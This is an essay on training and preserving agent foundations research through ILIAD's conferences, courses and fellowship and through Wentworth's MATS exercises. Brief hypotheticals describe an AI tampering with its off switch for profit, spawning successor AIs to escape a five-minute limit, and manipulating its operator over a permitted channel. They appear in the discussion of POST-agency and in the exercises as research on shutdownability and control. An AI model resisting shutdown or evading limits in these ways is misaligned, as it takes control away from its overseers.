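ILIAD founders Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel discussed with Matt MacDermott how to strengthen the field in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*. Ammann posted the discussion on November 30, 2023, seven months before MIRI's team left. They took the value of the research for granted. They did not set out to rescue MIRI's tradition, and by agent foundations they meant something broader than the decision theory and logic that MIRI was known for.

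MacDermott mainly asked whether agent foundations should keep its peculiar form or become more like an ordinary academic field. Most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents pursuing goals people don't want, and MacDermott thought existing theories of agency did little to explain or prevent this. So few people had worked on better theories that the lack of success proved little. MacDermott wanted many people with different kinds of expertise to try, in the hope that a small fraction would discover something fundamental.

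In Gietelink Oldenziel's view, much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise," small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders can't easily tell what such a group has achieved. It may have solved three parts of a problem but have nothing finished to show because it is stuck on the fourth. Frauds and people on the wrong track can look much the same. Gietelink Oldenziel guessed that 90 to 95 percent of academic science is irrelevant or bad, and concluded that the alignment field should make many highly specific bets, as a venture capitalist would.

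Arithmetic gives this some support. If 5 percent of groups are worth backing and nobody can tell which, a funder who backs ten at random has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of including at least one good one. Backing twenty raises the chance to 64 percent. But a funder who could recognize good groups would need to back far fewer, so the strategy is mainly a way to compensate for lacking that judgment.

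MIRI's team was a pocket of this kind, with a decade of partial results that few outsiders could judge. For an investor with a broad portfolio, two promising groups in other subjects might more than make up for losing it. But a group with ten years' experience of neural networks can't explain why MIRI's team gave up on a particular definition.

Ammann argued for variety on different grounds. Every theory leaves out some detail, and nobody knows in advance which details about agents are safe to ignore, so researchers should study the same thing from several angles and compare their findings. Ammann wanted the field to apply many methods to a narrow set of questions, with places where people from different approaches would meet. ILIAD is such a place. One of its founders later wrote, in a comment on *Research Reflections*, that they started it because they sensed more common ground between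 research directions than people assumed.

### Juniors who teach professors

The group's most original proposal was "Reverse MATS," in which juniors would bring in senior people. MacDermott pointed out that many junior people had read a great deal about alignment but lacked a mentor, while many senior academics had relevant skills but knew nothing about the field. A junior could therefore work as a research assistant to an expert in, say, information theory or complexity science, and the two could look for a connection to alignment together. MacDermott first called the idea "Anti-MATS," but readers took the heading as an attack on MATS.

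The junior's job would be to warn the professor about known mistakes. For example, people who read alignment forums know that the signal used to train an AI system need not become the system's goal. A busy professor starting from first principles could miss this and build a research program on the opposite assumption.

Ammann doubted that juniors should be central, and thought professors would need workshops, introductory texts and peers of their own. Gietelink Oldenziel said that academics respond more to ideas than to money, and that they have to believe a problem is interesting, solvable and, above all, one their own methods will work on. MacDermott gave Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, as an example of an academic who had made the move. Murfet and Crutchfield appear on the lists for both ILIAD and ODYSSEY, so the conferences have carried out at least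 the recruiting half of the plan.

However, Reverse MATS would not preserve much tacit knowledge. A well-read junior can pass on only what the forums already contain, and the professor's taste comes from another field. If all the senior people in a program had developed their judgment elsewhere, agent foundations might do well under its old name while the knowledge of MIRI's team disappeared.

In the comments on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, one reader objected to this side of the plan and complained that nobody in the dialogue was looking at the technical problems. The reader thought that wanting strangers to arrive with totally new agendas showed "a level of helplessness" that was unwarranted, since people who care about the field ought to have views on which problems matter. One of the three participants replied that they agreed.

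Another commenter thought the field needed more variety, because stressing particular problems too early would make everybody think alike. This commenter wanted more people to simply puzzle over agency, as Darwin and Faraday had explored their subjects before anyone had a theory. A third compared agent foundations to climate science, where researchers may choose a topic because they want to limit warming but spend their time studying how the climate works.

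After eminent biomedical researchers died, outsiders did some of the most cited work in their subfields, so newcomers with fresh approaches may well find something MIRI missed. But those outsiders could read what the researchers had published, whereas much of MIRI's work is unpublished. Recording what the old team knows is more urgent than bringing in new people, because the team's memories are fading and the field can recruit at any time.

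Becoming an ordinary academic field would also change which work gets done. ILIAD's organizers report that academics find alignment researchers sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to repeating existing work, while alignment researchers find academics slow, cautious and unable to abandon failed approaches. The organizers see a good deal of truth in both complaints. Academic habits would probably have corrected some of MIRI's errors sooner, but few universities would have paid a team to search for the right definitions for a decade. Holding the broad conference in Berkeley and the small one in Pittsburgh is a sensible compromise, as long as the small one continues.

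### A conversation after a talk

Demski has given the fullest account of what these meetings can do. In *Research Reflections*, written in late 2025, he describes ten years in which research partners kept drifting apart because, with no agreed standards, they had to follow their own tastes, which eventually conflicted. At the agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2025, he gave much the same talk he had been giving for a year. Garrabrant discussed it with him afterward. They had talked about such things before, but this conversation changed what Demski worked on.

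Demski spent part of the summer writing up the resulting ideas for ODYSSEY. Work by Garrabrant that he had until then admired from a slight distance became "urgently interesting," like the start of a calculation he wanted to finish. But Garrabrant later explained that Demski's version of the idea differed significantly from what he had meant. Demski remains interested in both versions. If old colleagues can misunderstand each other like this, a newcomer who talks to Garrabrant once is likely to do worse, and may never have a second conversation that corrects the misunderstanding.

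The conference also gave people a reason to write. Demski had found Eisenstat's thinking about concepts murky for several years, and Eisenstat's paper for ODYSSEY clarified some of it. Both papers describe the world using random variables. Demski treated a variable as a partition, a way of sorting possibilities into groups. For a roll of a die, the variable "odd or even" sorts the outcomes into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Eisenstat used the more standard definition and studied the maps between variables. After comparing the papers, Demski decided that Eisenstat's choice was better and hoped to rebuild his own work on it. Choosing between definitions is a matter of research taste, and the two papers let other people see such a choice being made.

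Other papers were less successful. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and a colleague call the paper they wrote for the first conference's proceedings "mediocre." That paper was about hidden variables that explain what separate observations have in common, as a coin's bias explains why two long runs of flips have similar proportions of heads. They had allowed such a variable to be partly random even when the observations were known. A stricter definition gave cleaner results, but they worried that it would apply to too little of the real world, which left them with an awkward caveat throughout the paper. About a year later they proved that wherever a variable of the looser kind exists, a strict one exists too, so they had not needed to choose. By explaining the mistake, they recorded reasoning that finished papers usually omit.

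These stories are about people with years of experience, and a newcomer would get much less of an expert's attention. Suppose that 12 of 120 attendees are experienced in agent foundations, and that each spends four hours a day talking with two newcomers at a time. In five days they provide 12 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 480 hours of contact, or about four and a half hours for each of the other 108 people. A mentor who met a MATS fellow for one hour a week would provide 12 hours over 12 weeks. The mentor would also see the fellow's ideas fail and could discuss why, while a conference ends long before anyone knows whether a suggestion was good.

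### What a hurricane showed about conferences

Economists have better evidence about ordinary participants from a cancelled conference. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The program was already complete, so economists can track what happened to the papers that would have been presented.

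De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, collected data on 29,142 papers from the cancelled meeting, the three before it and a similar Midwest series that went ahead every year. They subtracted the change among the Midwest papers from the change among papers in the affected series, as Azoulay and colleagues did with an unaffected group in their study of the coauthors of star scientists who died. Four years later, 14.5 percent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that holding the meeting would have raised that share by 5.7 percentage points, or 39 percent.

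This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 11 points. Comparing papers by the same author gives a larger effect, 9.1 points, but the four-year effect is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only closely matched papers. The study also leaves out any benefit of preparing a talk, since the authors had presumably already prepared theirs.

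De Leon and McQuillin distinguish two ways a conference could help a paper. The first, advertisement, is that people who hear the talk may cite the paper because they now know about it. The second, maturation, is that the author may improve the paper after getting comments and encouragement. Advertisement should mainly produce citations from people who attended the talk, while maturation should produce citations from everybody.

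Less established authors gained most. Their extra citations did not come disproportionately from other participants, which suggests that their papers had improved. Authors with stronger records showed a clear gain only in citations from people in the same session. Authors at the top ten universities showed no clear benefit overall.

This is encouraging for newcomers, but each of the political scientists' sessions had a discussant, whose job was to comment on the papers, and an unconference doesn't automatically provide one. At ILIAD, a student too shy to ask an expert for comments may go home without any. De Leon and McQuillin expect advertisement to matter more at meetings with more experienced participants and no discussants. ILIAD could fix this with little effort by assigning an experienced researcher to comment on each newcomer's session.

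Campos, Leon and McQuillin studied the same storm in *Lost in the Storm* (2018). They followed 17,467 academics and found that the cancellation made people on the program 16 percent less likely to write a paper together. The lost partnerships were between people at different institutions, mostly people already working on similar topics. Agent foundations researchers also share interests but work in scattered places, so they may have a lot to gain from a conference.

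But the political scientists' total output did not clearly fall. Those who missed the meeting seem to have found other coauthors, although Campos and colleagues could not establish this firmly. In a field as small as agent foundations, a researcher who misses a good coauthor may not find another.

Even brief contact can start a partnership. Campos and colleagues describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School that randomly assigned researchers to rooms for a brainstorming session. Participants were 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another room. They also mention a randomized trial of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, which led to more publications and grants. That workshop is the closest of these cases to teaching, but its participants already had faculty jobs, and the gains could have come from better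 career advice as easily as from better judgment about research.

None of these studies measured research taste. Citations, coauthors and grants show that people met, heard about each other's work and improved their drafts, but someone could do all of that and still choose poor problems. Watching two experts disagree over a definition plausibly teaches a newcomer something about how to choose one, and an unconference offers more chances to see this than prepared talks do. A few such arguments probably won't change anyone's judgment much, but a newcomer who meets a future mentor at one of them could benefit for years.

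Iliad could find out more by copying the Harvard experiment. It could randomly assign attendees to small groups for one afternoon, then check whether group members were more likely than other pairs to be working together a year later. With 150 attendees there are 11,175 possible pairs, which might be enough to reveal an effect. If only some of the groups included an experienced researcher, a test on unfamiliar research proposals could also show whether the newcomers in those groups had gained any taste.

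## The Iliad Intensive and Fellowship

Newcomers who attend an ILIAD conference have to learn the background elsewhere. Since April 2026, Iliad has taught it in a full-time course, the Iliad Intensive. Iliad also runs the Iliad Fellowship, in which people do research with a mentor for about three months. According to *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, excellent work in the course can lead to a place in the fellowship.

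The first Intensive ran for four weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Students attended five days a week from ten until six. Lunch and an afternoon break left about 6.5 hours of learning a day, which the organizers thought was near the limit of most people's concentration. The organizers compare the course to ARENA, a program that teaches the engineering side of alignment research, but the Intensive has more mathematics and less coding.

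Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants, selecting mainly for mathematical ability, though the bar was not especially high. An organizer told someone who had taken two calculus courses and one probability course, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough in April. Someone else who asked about a physics degree with some proof-based courses learned that it was sufficient and that "Claude can fill in the rest." Iliad expects later rounds to be more competitive, and *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* still gives estimated mathematical strength as the basis for selection.

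That criterion is slightly odd if good questions are about to become scarcer than proofs. If Claude can fill in an applicant's missing mathematics, it can presumably do the same for a researcher. But a student needs a lot of mathematics to see why a definition fails or to notice that an AI model has proved the wrong statement.

*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) reports that participants liked the course overall and recommend it. It also acknowledges that the teaching was uneven and that the choice of topics did not convince everyone. Acknowledging these flaws makes the praise more believable, but the praise, like AFFINE's ratings, shows only that participants were satisfied.

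### One day in twenty

Iliad planned the Intensive as 20 modules of one day each, or about 20 × 6.5 = 130 hours. The theory of learning gets the most time, with five days. Agent foundations has one module, D.3, which makes 6.5 hours, or 5 percent of the course. It covers:

- coherence arguments, which try to show that sensible agents must have utility functions, and the related Complete class theorem;
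- Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle;
- tiling agents and "Vingean reflection," which means reasoning about an agent too clever for you to predict its individual actions;
- logical induction and other ways to reason about mathematical statements whose truth is still unknown;
- functional and updateless decision theory, which deal with cases such as an agent whose choice somebody else can predict;
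- the thermodynamics of optimization, which applies ideas from physics to steering the world toward a goal.

An equal split would give each 65 minutes. The programmer who reported being able to work through "Logical Induction" needed most of a year to reach that point. The Intensive's students start with a stronger background in mathematics, but an hour is still only enough for the main definition, an example or two and a rough idea of why the theorem holds.

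D.3 is one of four modules on agency, which together take 26 hours, a fifth of the course. One of the others introduces reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and another covers the world models agents use to plan. Half of the remaining module is about AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world at once. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any world it considers. A student who has just proved theorems about AIXI is well prepared to understand why Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of embedded agents. A module outside this group covers recent work by Wentworth and Eisenstat on natural latents and condensation.

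A day like this can teach results and some framings. D.3 starts from the problem that people must reason about superintelligent agents before any exist and before anyone can learn from mistakes. Students can grasp that in a few minutes, and it explains why the field relies so heavily on proof. But the day leaves little time to teach taste. A student working through exercises with known solutions doesn't have to decide whether the question was worth asking. A teacher who divided the whole day equally among 16 students would have 24 minutes for each. Only a teacher who happened to know why MIRI's team dropped an idea could explain it to them.

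The students also spend a month together, so each can have the kind of conversation that MIRI's field guide recommends with any of fifteen others who have similar training.

The course may also do a lot for recruitment. Iliad scheduled five more Intensives for 2026, including a shortened one in Berkeley right after the summer conference, and said that cohorts might grow to 30. With 16 to 30 students each, these would bring the first-year total to about 100 to 170 people, several times the number now working on agent foundations. If one in twenty took up the subject, the field would gain five to eight people, who would then need someone to learn from.

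### A money pump and a missing assumption

The materials are public, so people outside the course can check them. In the comments on the release post, a dispute about coherence arguments showed how a clear course text can mislead a newcomer.

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cherries, and cherries to an apple. It has an apple and $10. A trader offers cherries in exchange for the apple and $1, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers the banana for the cherries and $1, and finally the apple for the banana and $1. The agent liked every trade, but it now has the same apple and only $7. Two more rounds would leave it with $1. Philosophers call this a money pump.

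From examples like this, the course text concludes that an agent that reliably avoids "dominated strategies" must behave as if it has a utility function. A dominated strategy is a plan that leaves the agent worse off than another plan it could have followed. The idea is an old one in the field, and Yudkowsky made the case for it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction for general readers.

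Elliott Thornley called the course materials "extremely cool and useful" but was surprised to find this claim in them with no reference to a well-known post against it, which he had written himself under the name EJT. The post, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that coherence arguments need a theorem showing that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected utility maximizer, and that no such theorem exists.

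The money pump works against preferences that go in circles. But a utility function also requires preferences to be complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between a concert ticket and a theater ticket, even when a dollar is added to either one, but prefers a concert ticket with a dollar to a concert ticket without one. No utility function u fits these preferences. Having no preference between the tickets requires u(concert) = u(theater), and having none after a dollar is added to the concert ticket requires u(concert + $1) = u(theater). So u(concert + $1) = u(concert), although the agent prefers the concert ticket with the dollar.

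A trader can also try to exploit this agent. The agent starts with the concert ticket and a dollar. The trader offers the theater ticket for both, and the agent accepts because it has no preference between them. The trader then offers the concert ticket, without the dollar, for the theater ticket. If the agent accepts again, it has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this sure loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Since it gave up the concert ticket with a dollar, it now refuses the concert ticket alone and goes to the theater, and its preferences are still incomplete.

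Famous theorems about expected utility show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Completeness is one of those conditions, so the theorems can't prove that preferences must be complete. The complete class theorem assumes that every outcome has a numerical loss.

*There are no coherence theorems* started an argument in 2023. One commenter on the EA Forum copy thought the post was wrong and that Thornley needed a much stronger case against completeness. Others complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. A year later, in an answer under *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, Thornley said that nobody had disputed the post's central claim that the theorem people had relied on did not exist.

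A better objection is that an agent following Thornley's rule looks from the outside like one with complete preferences. Having taken the theater ticket, it acts as if that ticket were worth at least as much as the concert ticket and a dollar. This is true of a single run. But imagine a second copy that starts with the theater ticket and a dollar, swaps both for the concert ticket and then refuses to go back. To explain both copies with one utility function, we would need

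u(theater) ≥ u(concert + $1) > u(concert) ≥ u(theater + $1) > u(theater),

which is impossible. A defender could assign utilities to whole histories instead of tickets and money, but then almost any behavior maximizes some utility function, and the conclusion says very little.

Thornley admitted to bias but thought the controversy had mostly ended in the post's favor. As evidence, Thornley cited Kosoy, the former MIRI research associate, who had called the argument in this form a "weak man," a version that some people really hold but that is easier to refute than the best one.

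Another commenter agreed that Thornley's point was "true and important" but suggested that people have a more direct reason for expecting utility maximizers, which is that many real tasks already come with a complete ranking of outcomes. A company prefers more profit to less, and a grantmaker may explicitly look for the highest expected impact per dollar. The commenter asked how one of Thornley's proposed agents would do such a task well and still let people shut it down.

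The proposal comes from *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025). POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories," where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, so the agent has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

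A small example shows how this could work with profit. An AI system running a business makes $10 if its owners shut it down after one day and $20 if they do so after two, and each is equally likely. Its expected profit is $15. For $1 it could tamper with the off switch, which would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10 percent. It would then expect

0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $19 = $18.

An ordinary profit maximizer tampers with the switch. An agent with POST compares $9 with $10 for the short run and $19 with $20 for the long one, and leaves the switch alone. It still prefers more profit to less within each length, so it has a reason to run the business well. However, Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents, though the agent wouldn't give up anything to do so secretly.

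Thornley is right about the logic, and the commenter is probably right that many useful AI systems will rank outcomes completely. But the commenter's reason is about the jobs people give to AI systems, while the course text made a claim about what any agent must be like to avoid sure losses. The difference matters because a student who believes the course text when choosing a research problem will think incomplete preferences are a dead end, and may never consider using them to keep AI systems under control.

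The course gives students most of what they need to find the mistake. The non-AIXI half of the AIXI module covers the conditions behind utility functions and what happens when you drop them. It also briefly distinguishes theorems about representing preferences from stronger ones about coherence. A very alert student could have connected this to the money pump and asked where completeness came from. That is a lot to expect of a student, since the people who wrote and taught the course had apparently not made the connection in the text.

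It took someone who knew the dispute to point out the problem, so this was contact with a practitioner, though in a comment thread rather than a classroom. It also shows that some of what newcomers miss is easy to write down, since a footnote saying that many researchers no longer accept the argument would have been enough. But the course lacked a person who knew the footnote was necessary, and students can't count on such a person reading everything they study.

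This matters more as the materials spread. Dovetail has put them on its fellows' reading list. The Iliad curriculum is also suggested reading for *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a Fields Institute graduate course that Yevgeny Liokumovich taught at the University of Toronto in autumn 2026. The course had room for 60 students and spent one week, with three hours of lectures, on agency and decision theory. Lang and colleagues invite corrections and plan to keep revising the materials, but a student who reads only the course text won't see Thornley's comment.

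### From a course to a research proposal

The Iliad Fellowship offers more of the contact that the Intensive lacks. It grew out of a pilot with PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt), which is known for bringing researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics into AI safety by pairing them with mentors. The pilot was a six-week residency for people with a background in mathematics, physics or a related field. Effective Altruism's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertised stipends of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. According to *PIBBSS research residency 2026*, residents would each work with an established researcher and finish with a detailed research proposal.

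The Fellowship kept the mentor and the proposal but doubled the time. Iliad planned the first cohort with PrincInt for June to August 2026. According to the program description that Opportunity Desk reposted, fellows build on research they already know and either join an existing line of work or start a new one. A later Effective Altruism listing includes $6,000 a month for travel and housing, and help finding donors to fund another 6 to 24 months of work. Admission is harder than for the Intensive. Iliad wants people who could be doing a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, though it doesn't require the degree. An organizer told one applicant that getting in was hard without substantial mathematical research experience or performing well in the Intensive.

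Asking for a proposal is a sensible way to teach research taste. Fellows have to choose a question, explain why it deserves a year or two, and say what they would do first, and a mentor can object to each choice while it is still easy to change. Exercises with solutions give no practice in this. But fellows leave without knowing whether their proposal was good. Donors will judge it fairly soon, but they may be judging how well the fellow writes. Follow-on funding is therefore important because it lets fellows do the research and find out whether they chose well, ideally while they can still discuss it with their mentor.

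It is less clear that fellows will learn the taste of agent foundations researchers in particular. The Effective Altruism listing includes simplicity theory, causality, abstractions, computational mechanics and the geometry of neural networks as possible topics. Causality and abstractions are close to what Garrabrant and Wentworth work on, but the other topics are less related. According to the program description, the mentors will be people who have connected "deep mathematics with empirical machine learning," which doesn't sound much like MIRI's old team. The choice of mentors matters more for preserving the team's knowledge than the number of fellowships.

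The number of fellowships has grown quickly. Iliad first scheduled a single autumn cohort, in London from September 7 to December 4, 2026, whose fellows could drop in on the Intensive's lectures. It then added cohorts in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, starting in October, November and December and lasting 11, 14 and 14 weeks. Iliad explained the additions by saying "Timelines are short," meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so the sooner people join the field the better. It also cited the number and quality of its applicants.

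The argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. A fellow who joins a project on trained neural networks may have useful results within weeks. Learning to choose good theoretical problems takes much longer, because feedback on whole projects is slow. Someone who begins in December 2026 may have had very little of that feedback by 2028. MIRI's leaders also thought time was short and concluded that they should stop supporting agent foundations.

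Short timelines are a better reason to put the most experienced people in front of newcomers now, while they remember what they tried. But four overlapping cohorts need a lot of mentors, and AFFINE's organizers had already found good ones scarce. Iliad can add courses and fellowships much faster than the field can gain people with ten years' experience. Mentoring also takes former MIRI researchers away from research that only a few people can do.

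It is too early to judge the results. The first Intensive students finished in spring 2026, and the fellows who started in June have had about three months to begin their proposed work. The December cohort will continue until March 5, 2027.

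## John Wentworth's apprenticeship and MATS training exercises

John Wentworth, whose unwritten ideas Duleba is now writing up, has tried two ways of teaching research skills in person. In 2021 he took on one apprentice, and in 2022 he trained two groups of MATS fellows with exercises he had mostly designed himself.

Wentworth gave his reasons for the first attempt in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021). Many important skills are so ingrained that the teacher doesn't notice them, let alone think to explain them. A student can still pick them up by watching the teacher work, trying the same thing and getting feedback, ideally every day. In a comment, Wentworth distinguished this from the more ordinary benefits of a mentor. A mentor who spots a mistake early saves the student time, but the student could have found it eventually from a textbook or a failed project. For skills the mentor can't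 explain, he called one-on-one contact "basically the only channel." Neither person may know what the mentor is doing differently, but the student hopefully learns to imitate it anyway.

He also argued that it is easier to train people in many skills than to find people who already have them. If research takes six unrelated skills and one person in ten has each, only one person in a million has all six. Teaching six skills at three months each would take a year and a half. But this assumes that somebody knows how to teach them, and Wentworth wanted to find out how.

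### One apprentice

Wentworth had planned to choose somebody at random from a shortlist, because success with an obviously exceptional student would have been weak evidence that the training worked. Before he could advertise, a LessWrong user called Aysajan asked publicly whether anyone wanted an apprentice. Aysajan taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Wentworth thought this background was typical enough, though he admitted that few people would have had the nerve to ask.

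They avoided alignment, which gives too little feedback to be good practice, and looked for other hard problems. Aysajan read through lists of unsolved problems, worked on modeling a change in Indian farm subsidies, and did writing exercises. Wentworth set no measure of success because he expected a good result to be obvious.

Wentworth later reported in the comments that the cycle of practice on hard problems never really got going. He had let Aysajan choose what to work on, and they spent a lot of the early months discussing how to choose. In hindsight, he would have assigned the problems and left choosing for later. He also realized late that Aysajan lacked the more basic skill of keeping a concrete example in mind while reading or hearing something abstract. Wentworth thinks learning this first would have made all the technical study more useful.

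One apprentice is weak evidence, but the order of teaching matters for research taste. If Wentworth is right, beginners gain little from practice in choosing problems until they can work on a problem chosen for them. A fellowship that ends in a research proposal, like Iliad's, would then suit people with research experience, whom Iliad tries to admit.

Other people copied the idea. Mowshowitz started *The Apprentice Thread* to match apprentices with mentors, and LessWrong's *Apprenticeship* page lists a series about learning to program in Python and a successful case of parenting mentorship. Another LessWrong user who tried it called the result a disaster for most of the apprentices, but later made a similar arrangement work with two people.

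### Groups of fellows

Wentworth next trained about a dozen MATS fellows in the summer of 2022. According to *MATS Models*, they had three weeks of training in a three-month program and worked in teams of three. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator," who drew out the others' ideas and wrote them up. After working with Aysajan and these teams, Wentworth concluded that, with the same amount of his attention, about three people working full-time in one room stay much more focused than people in other arrangements. The Princeton theorists who learned Feynman diagrams in a shared office had a similar advantage.

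That autumn he ran a longer version online. Fellows met four times a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour, for a total of roughly 24 hours. This is twice the time a fellow would get in weekly one-hour meetings with a mentor over 12 weeks, but the whole group shared Wentworth's time, and fellows spent much of it talking to each other.

In one early exercise, Wentworth set up a toy-car track on a table and asked small groups where to put a cup on the floor so that a ball rolling off the track would land in it. The groups could ask for any measurements they liked. When they had an answer, he released the ball, and everybody could see whether they were right. Most of the other exercises had no such check, including the four closest to the daily work of agent foundations.

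In the alignment game tree exercise, one person lists ideas for making AI safe. One or two partners write an objection under each, the first person tries to repair the idea, and the partners attack the repair. An unsigned document called *Alignment Game Tree*, which probably comes from one of these sessions, includes a proposal to give an AI only five minutes and limited resources for any task. The objection is that the AI could hand the task to another five-minute AI, and so on forever. One repair is to ban successors, but that requires a rigorous definition of a successor. Another is to build an AI that really cares about finishing in five minutes, but defining "cares" may be as hard as the original problem. The discussion of a separate proposal, to penalize the AI for effort, ends with the question of how to measure effort.

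The exercise trains people to notice which objections recur and to distinguish flaws that a clever repair can fix from problems that will defeat most plans. In this document the recurring obstacle is a missing definition, which supports the case for agent foundations. Wentworth believes that most newcomers waste years on minor problems or dead ends. He points out that he, Christiano and Garrabrant came by different routes to essentially the same problem of how to match the concepts inside an AI to things in the world. According to Wentworth, Christiano spent years on other approaches, then reached this problem within months of adopting a similar method of proposing and attacking ideas.

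That is one case, and Wentworth is judging it by the conclusions he reached himself. A learner's only check is whether a partner can answer the objection, and two beginners may both miss the answer. In the summer, about 15 people built one tree in a shared document, and many complained that it was unmanageable. Garrett, Chu and Johannes report in *How (not) to choose a research project* that it gave their team little idea of what to work on. Most objections applied to only one proposal, and people argued about whether they were real. The three then drew separate trees of problems rather than proposals and merged them. They avoided existing research to keep from copying it, but later thought they should have read some and then drawn a second tree.

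**Defining a boundary.** Before this session, fellows read a post by Critch on why boundaries, such as the one between an agent and its surroundings, might matter for AI safety. Groups of two or three then had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically with as few assumptions as possible. Everyone compared the results and chose one definition to sharpen or refute. The chosen definition depended on an idea of control, so they tried to define that too. Then they asked what the definition implied for an AI restricted to certain channels of communication, and what would go wrong if somebody relied on it heavily.

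For example, a group might say that B is a boundary between an inside I and an outside O if

P(O | I, B) = P(O | B),

so that anyone who knows everything about B learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. This seems right for a cell and its membrane. But any influence that leaves a cube of air in the middle of a room has to pass through the layer of air around it, so that layer may qualify as well, and the definition doesn't single out agents. An AI that talks its operator into something disastrous over a permitted text channel also leaves the equation intact.

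The exercise trains judgment about definitions, which Altair and others regard as the core of the field. Fellows can test a definition against examples and its intended purpose. This can show them that a definition is bad but not that it is good, and nobody in the group thought they had found the right one. One participant, who had never thought of trying such a thing, still found the exercise among the most useful and enjoyable sessions.

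In the **conjecture workshop**, one person tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical claim while a partner draws out the idea. *MATS Models* gives the steps, using a party as the example.

1. Tell a concrete story. Somebody wants ten people, who could all be doing different things, in one room on one night.
2. Make a concrete claim. The ten invitations have to give the same time and place.
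3. Generalize it. To steer part of the world into a small set of outcomes, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction."
4. Say what kind of mathematical object each thing in the claim is, and state the claim formally.
5. Change the example in every way the mathematics allows, and check that it still fits the intuition.

The partner keeps asking for concrete examples and never suggests answers, because a suggestion can easily replace a half-formed idea by accident. Wentworth says almost everyone is too polite in this role.

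A toy version shows what a finished claim looks like. Suppose the party happens only if all ten invitations name the same evening, and the host picks the evening for each invitation separately, using the same probabilities p₁, p₂, … every time. The chance of a party is then

p₁¹⁰ + p₂¹⁰ + … ≤ m⁹,

where m is the largest of the probabilities. For the party to happen at least nine times in ten, m must be at least 0.9^(1/9), or about 0.988. So a host who reliably gets a party, and picks each evening separately, must have practically settled on one evening beforehand. A partner could now ask what happens if the guests phone each other, which the formula ignores.

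The workshop trains people to see what an intuition implies. A proof or a counterexample shows whether the claim holds. This is a better check than the other exercises have, but it doesn't show whether the claim was worth proving.

Wentworth considers this the only autumn workshop he got wrong. Many fellows formalized a concept and stopped there, so they had a definition but nothing to prove. He thought he should have stressed that a conjecture usually needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them. In the party example, the separate picks and the reliable success are assumptions, and the settled evening is the conclusion. The participant who had liked the boundary session couldn't think of a suitable conjecture in time and practiced on a statement that didn't make much sense. This participant wanted to try again and remarked that finding a suitable conjecture is a challenge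 in itself.

This is the program's clearest example of the skills Wentworth had in mind when he argued for apprenticeship. He had previously run the workshop for people who needed different help, so he didn't foresee what this group lacked until he saw them get stuck. He could then explain it in two sentences, and anyone can now learn it from them. Evidently, some "illegible" skills can be written down once a teacher has seen a student struggle without them.

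**Feedback on plans.** In the last week, fellows spent a day answering questions about which problems matter most and why they weren't working on them. The next day they formed groups and made plans, which they presented to Wentworth on a virtual stage the day after. Wentworth's opinion was the only test of whether a plan dealt with an important problem and had some chance of making progress.

The participant found the session fun and interesting, but thought most of its value came from hearing what Wentworth found interesting, which people could also learn by reading his many posts. That is a point in favor of the forum canon. But the participant also said that a more concrete plan would have made the feedback more valuable. A mentor can offer more than his posts do only if the student brings something specific enough to criticize, and most people can't produce that in a day.

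### Learning to predict Wentworth

The summer group got more intensive feedback. For two days, fellows presented ideas to Wentworth while others tried to predict what he would say, and Yudkowsky took his place on a third day. Wentworth described this as training a "shoulder John." The name comes from the cartoon device, explained in *Shoulder Advisors 101*, of tiny advisors who appear when a character has to make a decision. The exercise is a group version of Nanda's advice to guess a mentor's answer before asking. Learners find out within minutes whether they guessed right, but only about Wentworth's opinion.

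Garrett and colleagues misread Wentworth's praise for their first project, a general method for finding the right mathematical definition of an intuitive concept. They were delighted when he called it "the best he's heard yet." In a footnote written in a simple cipher, they explain that it was among the first projects he had looked at and the others were even worse. They decided the project was silly after reading a book on probability and talking to another researcher. They dropped their second idea, a better version of information theory, when Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help and they didn't have a good one. They settled on an experiment to test how a certain kind of training changes a language model.

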